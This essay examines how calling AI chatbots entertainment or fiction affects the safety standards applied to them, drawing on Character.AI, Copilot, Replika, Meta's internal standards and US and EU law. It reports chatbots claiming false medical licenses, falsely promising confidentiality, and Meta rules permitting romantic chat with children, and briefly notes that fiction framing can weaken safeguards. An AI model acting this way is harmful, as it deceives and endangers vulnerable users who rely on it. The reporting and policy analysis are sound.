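# How labeling an AI product as entertainment or fiction lowers the safety bar applied to it

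## What an entertainment or fiction label is, and why it matters for safety

An *entertainment label* is any statement by a company that its product is for amusement, fiction or role-play and not for advice. A company can offer much the same chatbot as a friend, a game, a story, an assistant or a therapist, and the description helps to set the *safety bar*, meaning the tests, warnings, access limits and legal duties that a product must meet before and after release. Noam Shazeer, co-founder and then chief executive of the chatbot company Character.AI, said of an AI friend, "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature." He argued that a company can launch a friend quickly but will move slowly with a doctor, because a doctor has to be very careful about giving out false information.

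The remark comes from Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), a live conversation that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published on September 25, 2023, about a year after Character.AI opened to the public. Sarah Wang, the interviewer, was not a neutral party, having announced six months earlier in *Investing in Character.AI* (2023) that the firm was leading a funding round for the company and that Wang would join Character.AI's board. In the interview, Wang said that self-driving cars have to meet a different standard from an AI friend, and Shazeer responded by asking, "What standard do you hold a comic book you're reading to?"

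It is a fair question, and the answer depends on what sort of thing Character.AI is.

### Character.AI

Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had worked on conversational AI at Google, founded the company in November 2021. Shazeer told Wang that they left Google because large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. Users of their site create characters by writing a description and a greeting and adjusting the personality with sample conversations. They can then publish the character for strangers to talk to. Garfinkle, in *Character.AI's Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI* (2024), mentions characters based on Napoleon Bonaparte, Goku from the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* and Shazeer himself. People mostly use the site for *role-play*, conversation in which the chatbot speaks as a character.

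The service is large, though estimates of its size differ. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a lawsuit against the company, puts it at over 18 million characters and over 20 million monthly users. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports a later, lower figure from a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, dated October 13, 2026. Adams counted about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service. The company began closing open-ended chat to users under 18 in October 2025, and it is unclear from the declaration whether Adams's numbers date from before or after that closure. Wang had given the same two-hour average in March 2023.

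Adams made the declaration in a bankruptcy court. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and on December 2 it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer plans to keep the service running, but without the accounts of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

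The company has kept to Shazeer's description throughout. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, told CNN (2025) that AI could power a "personal entertainment experience" unlike anything in social media or television. In its bankruptcy papers, the company introduced itself to the court as "a first in kind artificial intelligence ('AI') entertainment platform", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

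Its investor had described a broader product. Wang's March 2023 announcement listed virtual experts, education, coaching, mental health, gaming, entertainment, and both platonic and romantic relationships as possible uses of AI companionship. Shazeer also told Wang that people wanted "very mixed use cases" and that the company did not want to tune the product for any one of them. The "entertainment" label therefore covered a product that its makers hoped people would use for many other purposes.

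### Four descriptions of the same software

An entertainment label on a chatbot can mean the purpose the company states, the disclaimer users see, the category and age rating in an app store, or the legal class that a regulator or court assigns. The same chatbot can be entertainment by some of these measures and not by others. Suppose a small company builds Juniper, a chatbot that speaks as a retired ship's nurse who keeps a tea shop and listens to her customers' troubles.

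On its website, the company calls Juniper an interactive story for adults. This stated purpose helps establish what lawyers call *intended use*, the purpose a maker gives a product through its claims and design. Intended use determines whether some rules apply. A company may state different purposes to different audiences. Its pitch to investors, for example, might present Juniper as a companion for people who live alone.

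Above the chat box the company has put a line explaining that Juniper is a computer program and cannot give medical advice. That is a *disclaimer*, a notice to users that limits what they should believe or expect. The line doesn't call Juniper fiction, and a user could accept every word of it and still take Juniper for a sincere friend. (Character.AI's own notice goes further and tells users that everything characters say is made up.)

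The company lists Juniper in the app store under "lifestyle", where it expects more people to browse, and answers the store's questions about violence, sex and other content. The store bases the app's *age rating*, the minimum age it displays for the app, largely on those answers. Juniper's rating is 13, regardless of what its website says about adults.

Then Juniper tells a user that she is a registered nurse and that he can safely double his dose. A state licensing board may call this nursing without a license. If the user is harmed and sues, a court may have to decide whether Juniper is a product or something closer to a novel. If it is a product, the company could face *strict product liability* (responsibility for harm from a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless). The company can argue for the legal classification it prefers, but it does not make the decision.

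Juniper counts as a story for adults, a program that cannot give medical advice, a lifestyle app for thirteen-year-olds or an unlicensed nurse, depending on who is asking and for what purpose, even though its code has not changed.

The Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character.AI on May 1, 2026, over a character named Emilie, whose description on the site read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The complaint alleges that users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April and that the character told a state investigator it held a Pennsylvania license. The state asked the court to find that the company was practicing medicine unlawfully. The allegations are hard to reconcile with Shazeer's distinction, because the company had decided to launch friends and leave doctors for later, yet its platform included a character presented as a doctor.

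### Why fiction gets lighter rules

The case for going easy on fiction is strong, and Shazeer's comic book draws on all of it.

A novelist who writes about a quack prescribing mercury for a fever is not giving medical advice. Nobody has put the prescription forward as true, so nobody can be accused of lying or of carelessness with the facts. An actor who plays a surgeon needs no medical license for the same reason. Role-play with a chatbot looks, if anything, like a clearer case than the novel, because the user is unlikely to be deceived by the character. The user has often written or chosen that character, and also writes half of the scene.

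The audience matters as well. Rules about professional advice exist because people act on the advice and mostly can't check it themselves. A patient takes what the doctor prescribes, but people reading the mercury scene don't act on it. When nobody acts on a false statement, it does little damage, so a duty of accuracy would protect no one. It would also make fiction worse, because villains need to be able to lie and a ghost story won't frighten anyone if it keeps stopping to explain that ghosts don't exist. For this kind of work, Shazeer is right to call making things up a feature.

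Fiction also has a value as expression that most consumer goods lack. Novels, plays and games deal with suicide, cruelty and seduction because people want to think about these things, and some readers learn from them for the first time that someone else has felt as they do. A rule that held authors responsible for harm to the most vulnerable person who might read their work would reduce the amount of such fiction, because cautious publishers would drop difficult books long before a court ordered them to. Someone would also have to decide which stories were safe.

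A defender of AI friends can also argue that delay harms people. Shazeer spoke of billions of lonely people and wanted to push ahead now, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". If the product comforts people, each year of extra testing is a year they go without that comfort. Readers may doubt the premise, but the argument is serious, and regulators of medicines have to consider it too.

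Fiction is still subject to some rules. Films and games carry age ratings, and a neighbor can sue a novelist for libel. But these rules mostly concern whether the material suits its audience or injures a real person, and seldom whether a character's advice is sound.

The case for holding fiction to a lower safety standard rests mostly on the assumptions that the speaker asserts nothing and that the audience does not rely on the words. The value of free expression cannot easily replace these assumptions. It does little to excuse a doctor who gives a careless diagnosis to a patient who then acts on it. A novelist differs from that doctor because the novelist has not diagnosed anyone and no patient is relying on the novel for a diagnosis.

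### Where a companion chatbot differs from a comic book

A *companion chatbot* has a lasting persona and is built for an ongoing relationship with the user. A *general assistant*, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, is a chatbot that its maker offers for many tasks. The terms describe how companies design and offer products, but conversations don't always fit the product's category. A general assistant will play a pirate on request. Garfinkle, a reporter at *Fortune*, asks Character.AI's made-up version of Stephen King for real feedback on passages from her articles, which is harmless.

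A comic book is finished before anyone buys it, so every reader gets the same pages and a parent or reviewer can look through them first. A companion chatbot writes each reply for one person, from what that person has just typed, and no editor sees it before it arrives. Shazeer told Wang that television characters and celebrities are "imaginary friends that don't know you exist", whereas the friend he was building was supposed to know its user. In 2023 it could keep track of only about the last half hour of a conversation. Shazeer considered this a defect and wanted users to be able to load in massive amounts of information, so that it could know "like a billion things about you".

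If a chatbot playing a wizard tells a user that the moon is made of glass, nobody has asserted anything. This is less clear if the user writes that she has stopped taking her heart medicine and asks the wizard whether that is safe. If the wizard says yes, the answer is still a line in a story, but it is about her and a real medicine. It is hard to say who has asserted that she is safe, because the wizard does not exist, the company never wrote or read the sentence, and the user only asked. Someone could argue that the answer is therefore still fiction, and that argument is harder to refute than it looks. But even if it is right, she may act on the answer.

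Shazeer's comic-book comparison also addresses only false information, and much of what might go wrong between a person and an AI companion involves no falsehood. A character might encourage a user to drop her friends, or continue a love scene when the user is in danger. Someone could accept that an invented friend doesn't have to tell the truth and still want it tested for how it responds to a user in crisis. Shazeer's argument supports a lower standard for accuracy, but he gave no separate reason to lower other safety standards.

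*Emotional reliance* means regular dependence on a chatbot for comfort, company or guidance. User reports are better evidence of it than the average of two hours a day, which does not establish reliance because people also spend two hours on a video game without asking it for guidance. Harrison Dupré, a critic of the company, writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that the site's chatbots acted as young users' friends, therapists, confidantes and romantic partners, including as the partner of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024. Wang, a supporter of the company, had described similar uses favorably before Shazeer mentioned comic books. Wang credited an "AI Life Coach" on the site with better sleep and less stress, and wrote that the team regularly heard from users about deeply personal conversations, including some who had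 turned to characters for emotional support when they felt low.

The stories show that the company had heard of such reliance by March 2023, but not how common it was, because Wang was promoting an investment and probably picked the best ones. One user told the team that a character had talked them out of leaving high school, even though the user presumably knew the character was invented.

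## What companies say in their terms, disclaimers and internal rules

Shazeer was talking to an investor when he called an AI friend "just entertainment", but companies also put such labels in documents. Terms of use and disclaimers mostly determine who bears the loss when a chatbot gets something wrong. Internal rules, training guidelines and access limits determine what the chatbot will do and who may use it. A label that only shifts the loss to the user may therefore leave the safety bar unchanged.

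One way to tell what a document does is to imagine the company deleting it. If Juniper's maker deletes the line saying that she cannot give medical advice, she will still talk about doses as before, although her users may take her more seriously and the company may find it harder to defend itself in court. If the maker deletes an instruction to refuse questions about doses, she will start answering them.

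### Microsoft Copilot

In the *Copilot Terms of Use* that took effect on October 24, 2025, Microsoft (2025) told users that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only," though Copilot is a general assistant that few people would class as entertainment. The company also warned that Copilot can make mistakes and may not work as intended, and added, "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice. Use Copilot at your own risk."

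The terms covered the stand-alone Copilot apps, the Copilot websites, and conversations with Copilot inside other Microsoft apps or on other companies' platforms. They did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate service tied to Microsoft's office software, unless a particular app adopted them. When the entertainment clause became a joke online, Office Watch, a news site about that software, pointed out that the clause had never applied to every Copilot user.

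The entertainment label fitted badly even with Microsoft's own description of Copilot. In the same terms, Microsoft welcomed users to "your personal AI companion", set out rules for shopping through Copilot, and made users solely responsible for "Actions", the tasks that Copilot carries out on their behalf. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) contrasted the clause with Microsoft's advertising, which promoted Copilot for serious work such as devising a business strategy.

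In April 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson told the magazine PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing, that it was "no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today", and that the company would change it in the next update. Microsoft gave the same statement to the news site Windows Latest, which reported that the company regards Copilot as suitable for all uses.

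Earlier versions of the terms partly support this explanation. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* described the chatbot as a service "for entertainment purposes", without the word "only", and told users not to take advice "of any kind" from it. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, versions going back to 2023 lacked the exact line that users found in 2026, and Microsoft had "rewritten and reorganized" the terms in October 2025. So the phrase was old, but Microsoft had recently revised the sentence around it and made the label stronger. It had also narrowed the warning from all advice to "important advice", which is odd for a product labeled as only for entertainment.

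It is unclear whether Microsoft has kept its promise. Windows Latest found the entertainment clause still on the company's website on April 10. On September 30, Microsoft introduced a new version of its Services Agreement, the general contract that also applies to Copilot users. In *Updates*, its summary of the changes, Microsoft says it renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. The entertainment clause was in the separate Copilot terms, so the new Services Agreement does not show that Microsoft has removed it.

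Microsoft's other descriptions of Copilot are hard to reconcile with the entertainment label. Its *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)*, dated August 18 (Microsoft, 2026), lists the intended uses for people with personal accounts, including research, studying for tests, comparing products, sending email and managing files. Poems, jokes and stories make up one entry in a long list. In November, Microsoft introduced Copilot on its front page as "AI built to help you get things done".

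Microsoft merged the consumer Copilot app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app in August and September, according to Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026). The combined app holds a user's personal and work accounts, keeps their data separate, and shows a different background color for each. If the entertainment clause still applies to personal accounts, a user can presumably switch from a product labeled as entertainment to an office tool by choosing another account from a menu.

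The entertainment label appears, from the documents, to have limited Microsoft's liability rather than lowered Copilot's safety bar. The best evidence is a nearly identical clause in Microsoft's 2024 supplemental terms for Copilot with commercial data protection, a version for organizations. There Microsoft repeated the old Bing warning almost word for word, including that Copilot was not error-free, that users should not take advice of any kind from it, and that they used it at their own risk. It left out only the statement about entertainment. Since Microsoft could write much the same warning without that statement, the statement probably added little to it.

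Other companies also warn users about their chatbots' output without calling the products entertainment. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* quotes OpenAI's terms, under which people use ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. ITPro found similar language in the terms of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and a milder warning from Anthropic that Claude's output may be inaccurate.

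Microsoft also did not treat Copilot's content as fiction. Its October 2025 terms forbade users to create violence, gore or anything "otherwise disturbing or offensive", which would rule out most crime novels. In the transparency note, Microsoft reports that testers attacked Copilot before release to find its weaknesses, and that filters check each prompt for harmful content before a model answers. This is the company's own account, but nothing in it suggests that the entertainment label affected the engineers' work.

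The Services Agreement also suggests that Microsoft expects people to use its AI services for more than entertainment. ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms, records a rule in the September 2026 version against using them for decisions that affect someone's finances, job or legal position "without appropriate human oversight". The same agreement limits what a user of a free service can recover from Microsoft to $10.

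The Copilot clause is therefore weak evidence that an entertainment label lowers safety standards. It is better evidence about whether people avoid relying on products labeled as entertainment, as the label assumes. Microsoft told people not to rely on Copilot for anything important while advertising it for important work, and it disowned the entertainment wording because of how people were using the product.

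### Character.AI's disclaimers

Character.AI is a harder case, because much of what its users do really is role-play. The company described its purpose as helping people connect, learn and tell stories through "interactive entertainment". For its first two years, it showed users a short reminder in the chat window that everything characters say is made up.

In late 2024, after the mother of Sewell Setzer III had sued Character.AI over his death, the company revised the reminder and put the new version in every chat. In the wording preserved by ConductAtlas, the company tells users that this is "an A.I. chatbot and not a real person", instructs them to "Treat everything it says as fiction", and warns them not to rely on what it says as fact or advice. ConductAtlas' *AI content treated as fiction disclaimer*, based on a copy from July 2026, lists the same instruction under the company's terms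 of service.

Besides changing the tone, Character.AI replaced a description of the characters' speech with an instruction to users. The new line also contains both assumptions behind lighter rules for fiction, namely that the company does not vouch for what a character tells a user and that the user does not rely on it. Character.AI can establish the first by declaring it, but it can only ask users not to rely on what they are told.

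In December 2024 the company also said that characters with words such as "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names would carry an additional, stronger notice telling users not to rely on them for professional advice, acknowledging that the general notice might not be enough when the story was about getting help. A notice that depends on a character's name can miss credentials that appear elsewhere. Emilie, the character in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, had her title only in her description.

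Users may also believe what a chatbot tells them despite the notice above the chat. Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, complained in June 2025 about therapist characters on the platforms of Character.AI and Meta. It quoted chatbots telling users that "of course everything you say to me is confidential", although both companies' terms allow them to use what people type for purposes that include product development and marketing. The example weakens the idea that a fictional character asserts nothing. Although the therapist's training and office are part of the story, her promise of confidentiality is about how a company will handle a real person's messages. Someone who followed the notice and treated the promise as fiction would not be misled, but someone who believed it might disclose things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

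Character.AI knew that some users doubted even the first part of its notice. In a complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General cites a help center page for users whose character had begun to talk as if a real person were typing, and who wondered whether somebody was watching the chat. Companies usually write help pages about questions users have asked, so the page suggests that some users were confused, though it doesn't show how many.

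Most of this language could be removed overnight and the characters would go on talking in the same way. The same is true of Character.AI's terms of service. In the passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, users agree to "bear all risks associated with" what the chatbots generate, and according to the archive, the company caps its liability at $100. The passage also shows that the company does not screen content before users see it, which is better evidence of its safety bar than the word "fiction" is.

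### What Character.AI changed for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, and to limit them to two hours a day until then (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

In place of chat, it offered minors Stories, a format in which the user picks a few characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organization, says that in January 2026 minors were left with pre-created scenes and videos. It judged that this reduces the chance of an inappropriate reply, but found that minors could still read the opening messages of characters they could no longer talk to, including some depicting Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell.

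Character.AI took open-ended chat away from teenagers but kept stories, the format that most resembles a book. Stories are fiction, but the company had described everything its chatbots said to teenagers as fiction too. If that label had been enough to make a conversation safe, the company would have had no safety reason to prefer one format to the other.

The company may have had a less flattering reason for the ban. Nolan connects the decision with lawsuits and pressure from regulators, and a company can drop a feature because it is expensive to defend without believing that it is dangerous. The ban is therefore not necessarily an admission of danger. Whatever the reason, it raised the safety bar for one group of users while the label stayed the same.

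### Replika's two descriptions

A company can reach a similar position without calling its product entertainment. Luka has advertised its companion chatbot Replika since 2017 mainly as a friend, and later as "the AI companion who cares". In its terms of service, Luka has described Replika as a way to improve users' mood and emotional well-being, but has also said that it is not a healthcare provider and that Replika is not a mental health service.

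Luka's denial has roughly the same effect as Character.AI's fiction notice, since each company disclaims the role that would bring professional duties. But while people can enjoy a ghost story without believing it, it is much harder to see how a friend could improve someone's mood if that person gave no weight to what the friend said. Luka's wellness claim therefore depends on users relying on Replika to some degree, which a fiction label implies they won't do. Anyone defending lighter rules for Replika will need an argument other than the one about novels.

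### Meta's internal standards

Companies write their public terms for customers and judges, so those terms are a poor guide to what a company tells its own staff. Internal rules rarely become public, but in August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published extracts from Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document, which runs to more than 200 pages, set out what the people building and training Meta's chatbots should treat as acceptable behavior. Members of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

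Meta had marked it as acceptable for a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The company prohibited more extreme responses, including describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed a chatbot to make false statements about real people if the chatbot openly acknowledged that they were untrue.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. His statement is hard to reconcile with the list of departments that had approved the standards, although the approvers may not have read every passage of a long document closely.

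Meta's standards are evidence of a low safety bar as well as limited liability, because without them its staff would have had different instructions about which replies to accept. Meta noted in the document that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal or even preferable, but a safety bar only sets the minimum.

It is less clear how far an entertainment label was responsible. The published extracts give Meta's verdicts on sample conversations but little of its reasoning, so they do not show that anyone at the company approved romantic talk with children *because* it was role-play. The rule about false statements shows the effect of a fiction label more clearly, because a notice that something was untrue was enough for Meta to accept a reply it would otherwise have rejected.

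### How the makers of general assistants treat fiction

OpenAI and Anthropic offer general assistants, and both publish rules for what the assistant should do when a user asks it to pretend. They have a practical reason to limit what they allow when the assistant is pretending, since users can sometimes weaken a chatbot's safeguards by framing a request as fiction.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec, a public document that it revises every few months. The company allows a good deal of creative work, including work on dark subjects, and permits material in a story that it would not want in a plain answer. To that extent, the fictional frame does lower the bar, for the same reasons that protect novelists. Some limits apply even in fiction, such as OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors in any context.

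OpenAI addressed companionship more directly in two revisions in late 2025. In October, it added a section meant to discourage replies that could feed a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In December, it added principles for users under 18, which rule out immersive romantic role-play with teenagers. OpenAI specified that its limits for teenagers apply even when the user presents the request as fictional or hypothetical. By contrast, Meta's staff standards had allowed romantic conversation with a child a few months earlier.

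Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to stating the philosophical argument for fiction outright. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions. When a user sets up a role-play and Claude speaks as a character, Claude is not lying, because both know the words are not Claude's own first-person claims. This rests on the assumption that someone speaking as a character asserts nothing, which seems right for a general assistant.

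But Anthropic does not lower the rest of the safety bar for role-play. Claude should drop the character when the role-play is a way around its other rules or appears to be harming the user, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Sincerity can be hard to judge, because a user may ask "Are you real?" as a line in the story and later ask it sincerely in the same words, and the model has only the conversation to go on.

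## What laws and regulators' guidance make depend on a product's purpose

Legislatures and agencies decide how much legal effect a product's label has. Some laws apply to a product based on the purpose its maker states, so a company can avoid them by rewriting its website. Others apply based on what the product can do, and the company would have to change the software to avoid them. Most laws combine the two approaches, which matters a good deal for companion chatbots because they can do much more than their makers promise.

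### Fortune-telling for amusement

The law made an exception for entertainment long before chatbots existed. New York makes it a crime to tell fortunes for a fee, or to use claimed occult powers to "give advice on personal matters". The statute, published on the New York State Senate's website as *Fortune telling*, exempts people who do these things in a show or exhibition "solely for the purpose of entertainment or amusement". The legal reference site FindLaw's *Fortune telling* page lists the statute as current on January 1, 2026.

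The exception fits both assumptions behind lighter rules for fiction, because a stage mind reader makes no serious claims and the audience doesn't make major decisions based on the act. But it covers a reading only if the reading is part of a show and its sole purpose is amusement. If a palm reader privately tells a widow whether to remarry, a sign in the window calling the reading entertainment does not obviously make it part of a show.

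Spotlight PA (2024) describes a tarot reader in Hanover, Pennsylvania, a state with a fortune-telling law. Owners of similar shops had advised the tarot reader to post a notice that the readings were "for entertainment purposes only", the phrase Microsoft later used for Copilot. A local police official still warned that the department would have to investigate any complaint.

A New York tearoom went further in the 1950s. Its menu offered free readings "in the spirit of fun and amusement only", and the complainant in *People v. Rosenberg* (New York City Magistrates' Court, 1957) had also signed a slip agreeing that the reading did not predict the future and accepting it only as entertainment. The case went to court despite the menu and the slip. The slip resembles Character.AI's instruction to treat everything a character says as fiction, because both ask customers to agree beforehand not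 to believe what the business tells them.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8682A* (2026) would repeal the statute without replacing it; the bill was still in committee in June. The sponsor's first draft would have made the attorney general responsible for stopping readers who knowingly lie about facts to get money, or who threaten supernatural harm to customers who won't pay, while leaving good-faith readings alone. Under that draft, how the reader treated the customer would have mattered more than whether the reading was a show.

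### How the FDA works out what a product is for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks a similar question about health software, with more at stake for the company. The maker of a medical device may have to run clinical trials before selling it, while the maker of a wellness app can usually just release it. There are four steps:

1. Identify the product's intended use.
2. Decide whether that use is medical. It is medical if the maker intends the product to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body.
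3. If the use concerns only general wellness, check that the product is low-risk. The FDA leaves low-risk wellness products alone.
4. If the use is medical, decide how much harm the product could do. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk devices and regulates the rest.

A company often goes through the steps by itself, because the agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to decide whether they are devices.

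The FDA can look beyond a company's claims when it determines a product's intended use. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labeling. Their advertising and statements can show that intent, as can the product's design and distribution. The agency may also consider whether a company knows that people use its product for a purpose the company neither labels nor advertises. The law firm Sidley (2021) concluded from the latest revision of the rule that a maker's promotional claims were no longer the "linchpin" of the decision.

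If the FDA has already authorized or exempted a device, it will not infer a new use solely because the company knows that health care providers use the device that way. This protection does not cover a companion chatbot that the FDA has neither authorized nor exempted. The stories Wang published in 2023, about users who turned to Character.AI's characters when they felt low, would at least be relevant to what the company knew. They might not make the chatbot a medical device, because comfort is not treatment for a disease, and the rule permits but does not require the agency to draw an inference.

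At the later steps, the outcome depends mostly on how a product's claims are worded. In 2016, Congress excluded software for a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, provided that the software is unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 6, counts claims about relaxation, stress, sleep or self-esteem as wellness claims, but not a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder. In a middle category, an app that records someone's sleep, work and exercise can claim that this tracking, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".

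A company can say that its app manages stress, or that it may help people live well with anxiety, and avoid the device rules. If the company says that the same app treats an anxiety disorder, the wellness policy no longer covers it. The FDA applies the same distinction to games. It includes video games among possible wellness products, but excludes a computer game whose maker claims that it will diagnose or treat autism.

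The check for low risk consists of three questions: whether the product pierces the skin, whether it is an implant, and whether it involves "an intervention or technology" that may endanger people without specific controls, such as a laser or radiation. The guidance's examples of risky products are sunlamps, implants, lasers, electrical stimulation and blood tests, and none of its nine worked examples is a chatbot, though someone could argue that talking with a suicidal person belongs under the third question. The questions work well enough for an app that plays soothing music but are a poor fit for a product whose dangers come from what it tells people.

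The FDA excludes products from the wellness category if their "labeling, advertising, user interface, or functionality" includes treatment guidance meant to direct medical care. The exclusion appears in a discussion mostly about wearable sensors. If the agency applied it to chatbots, Juniper's advice to double a dose would count against treating her as a wellness product, even though the website calls her a story. The agency also cautions that being in the wellness category does not establish that a product is safe or that it works.

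### The FDA's November 2025 meeting

On November 6, 2025, a committee of outside advisers to the FDA met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. By then the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). It had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind. Tens of thousands of mental health apps were available, and most of the commercial ones were wellness apps that the FDA had neither reviewed nor authorized.

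The FDA committee's session was about devices that their makers intend for mental health conditions. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that it would not focus on "broadly available generative AI tools", according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). This limit makes sense for a committee on medical devices, but it left out the chatbots that people were already using for support.

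The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical chatbot therapist that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused ordinary therapy. The members saw benefits, especially for people who live far from a therapist. They also wanted a great deal of evidence, including trials that compare the product with something better than a waiting list and count the danger signs it misses. After release, they wanted the company to watch for overuse and for changes in the model's behavior. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the members advised that the label include a clear statement that the system is not a human therapist, crisis information, and a warning about overuse.

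The FDA then described more ambitious versions of the imaginary product: one sold without a prescription, one that diagnosed depression without a clinician, and one that diagnosed and treated several conditions "related to sadness" in people who had never seen a professional about them. The committee thought the last version carried the highest risk. Yet someone who feels sad and asks a companion chatbot what is wrong with her may be getting something quite similar, with the main difference that the company hasn't called it treatment.

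Several speakers criticized the boundary between product categories. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a gray area in which companies market products for other purposes but people use them as mental health tools. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research organization, argued that the categories overlap because a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

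Zuckerman's objection is the most damaging of these because a conversation's purpose can change in a minute, while the company's stated purpose stays the same. The committee discussed a similar problem, which was how to keep a device's function from shifting away from its intended use after release. But its advice concerned products that already have a medical purpose, so companies that avoid medical claims don't receive it.

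Thomas Hull, a psychologist speaking for Slingshot AI, defended the company's app Ash as a low-risk wellness product. He argued that people turn to generative AI because they can't get care, that well-designed products can help them, and that existing rules already cover the main risks. Ash gives users repeated reminders that it cannot diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care. Committee member Tom Maddox doubted that reminders alone could stop people from trusting a machine too much, and suggested that regulators might have to limit what such systems may do.

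Hull has a point about access. If the FDA treated every chatbot people confide in as a medical device, general assistants might need clinical trials, and many people would lose something they find useful during the trials. But the present rules put careful companies in an awkward position. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee about Therabot, a chatbot that improved symptoms of depression and anxiety in a randomized trial. A company that wants to advertise a result like that has to accept the rules for devices, while a competitor with no trial can promise to ease stress and release its chatbot without review.

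### Intended purpose in European device law

European law relies even more on the manufacturer's description of its product. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, treating or alleviating disease. The *intended purpose* is the use that the manufacturer gives in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The definition does not include how customers are known to use the product, which the American rule treats as possible evidence. The regulation's preamble also excludes lifestyle and well-being software.

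The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar approach in 2012, under the older device law. BioSemi sold a system that records electrical signals from the human body, including the brain, and stated that it was not for medical use. Its competitor Brain Products argued that the system was a medical device anyway because of what it did. The court disagreed and held that equipment for studying the body is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends a medical purpose.

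This is fair to makers of laboratory equipment, whose customers know what they are buying. It is less fair to a lonely person using a companion chatbot, who has probably not read the statement of intended purpose. But advertisements also count toward the intended purpose, so a maker cannot deny a medical purpose and then advertise one. A website's promise to relieve depression can override a disclaimer further down the page.

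### State bans on AI therapy

By November 10, 2026, seven US states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). The Illinois and Nevada bans, both from 2025, depend a good deal on what a company offers or claims, not only on the kind of conversation its chatbot has.

Illinois forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health. Read literally, "improve" might cover Replika, whose maker has promised better mood and emotional well-being. But Illinois also exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and are not presented as therapy, so how a company describes its product can affect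 whether the law applies.

Nevada forbids companies from supplying an AI system that they have specifically programmed to do the work of a mental health professional. It also forbids them from representing that a chatbot can provide mental health care, or that one of its personas is a therapist or a doctor. Because the ban covers personas, it applies to role-play, and a company cannot safely call its whole platform fiction if it gives a character a psychiatrist's title.

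In both states, an AI companion that talks with someone about their troubles every night, without ever calling this therapy, has a good chance of avoiding the ban. The legislators may have wanted this, since friends also listen to troubles without a license. Pennsylvania's case over Emilie rests on an older kind of law, the state's Medical Practice Act.

### California's companion chatbot law

By contrast, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The definition doesn't mention the company's purpose, so an AI friend that a company calls entertainment would still be a companion chatbot in California.

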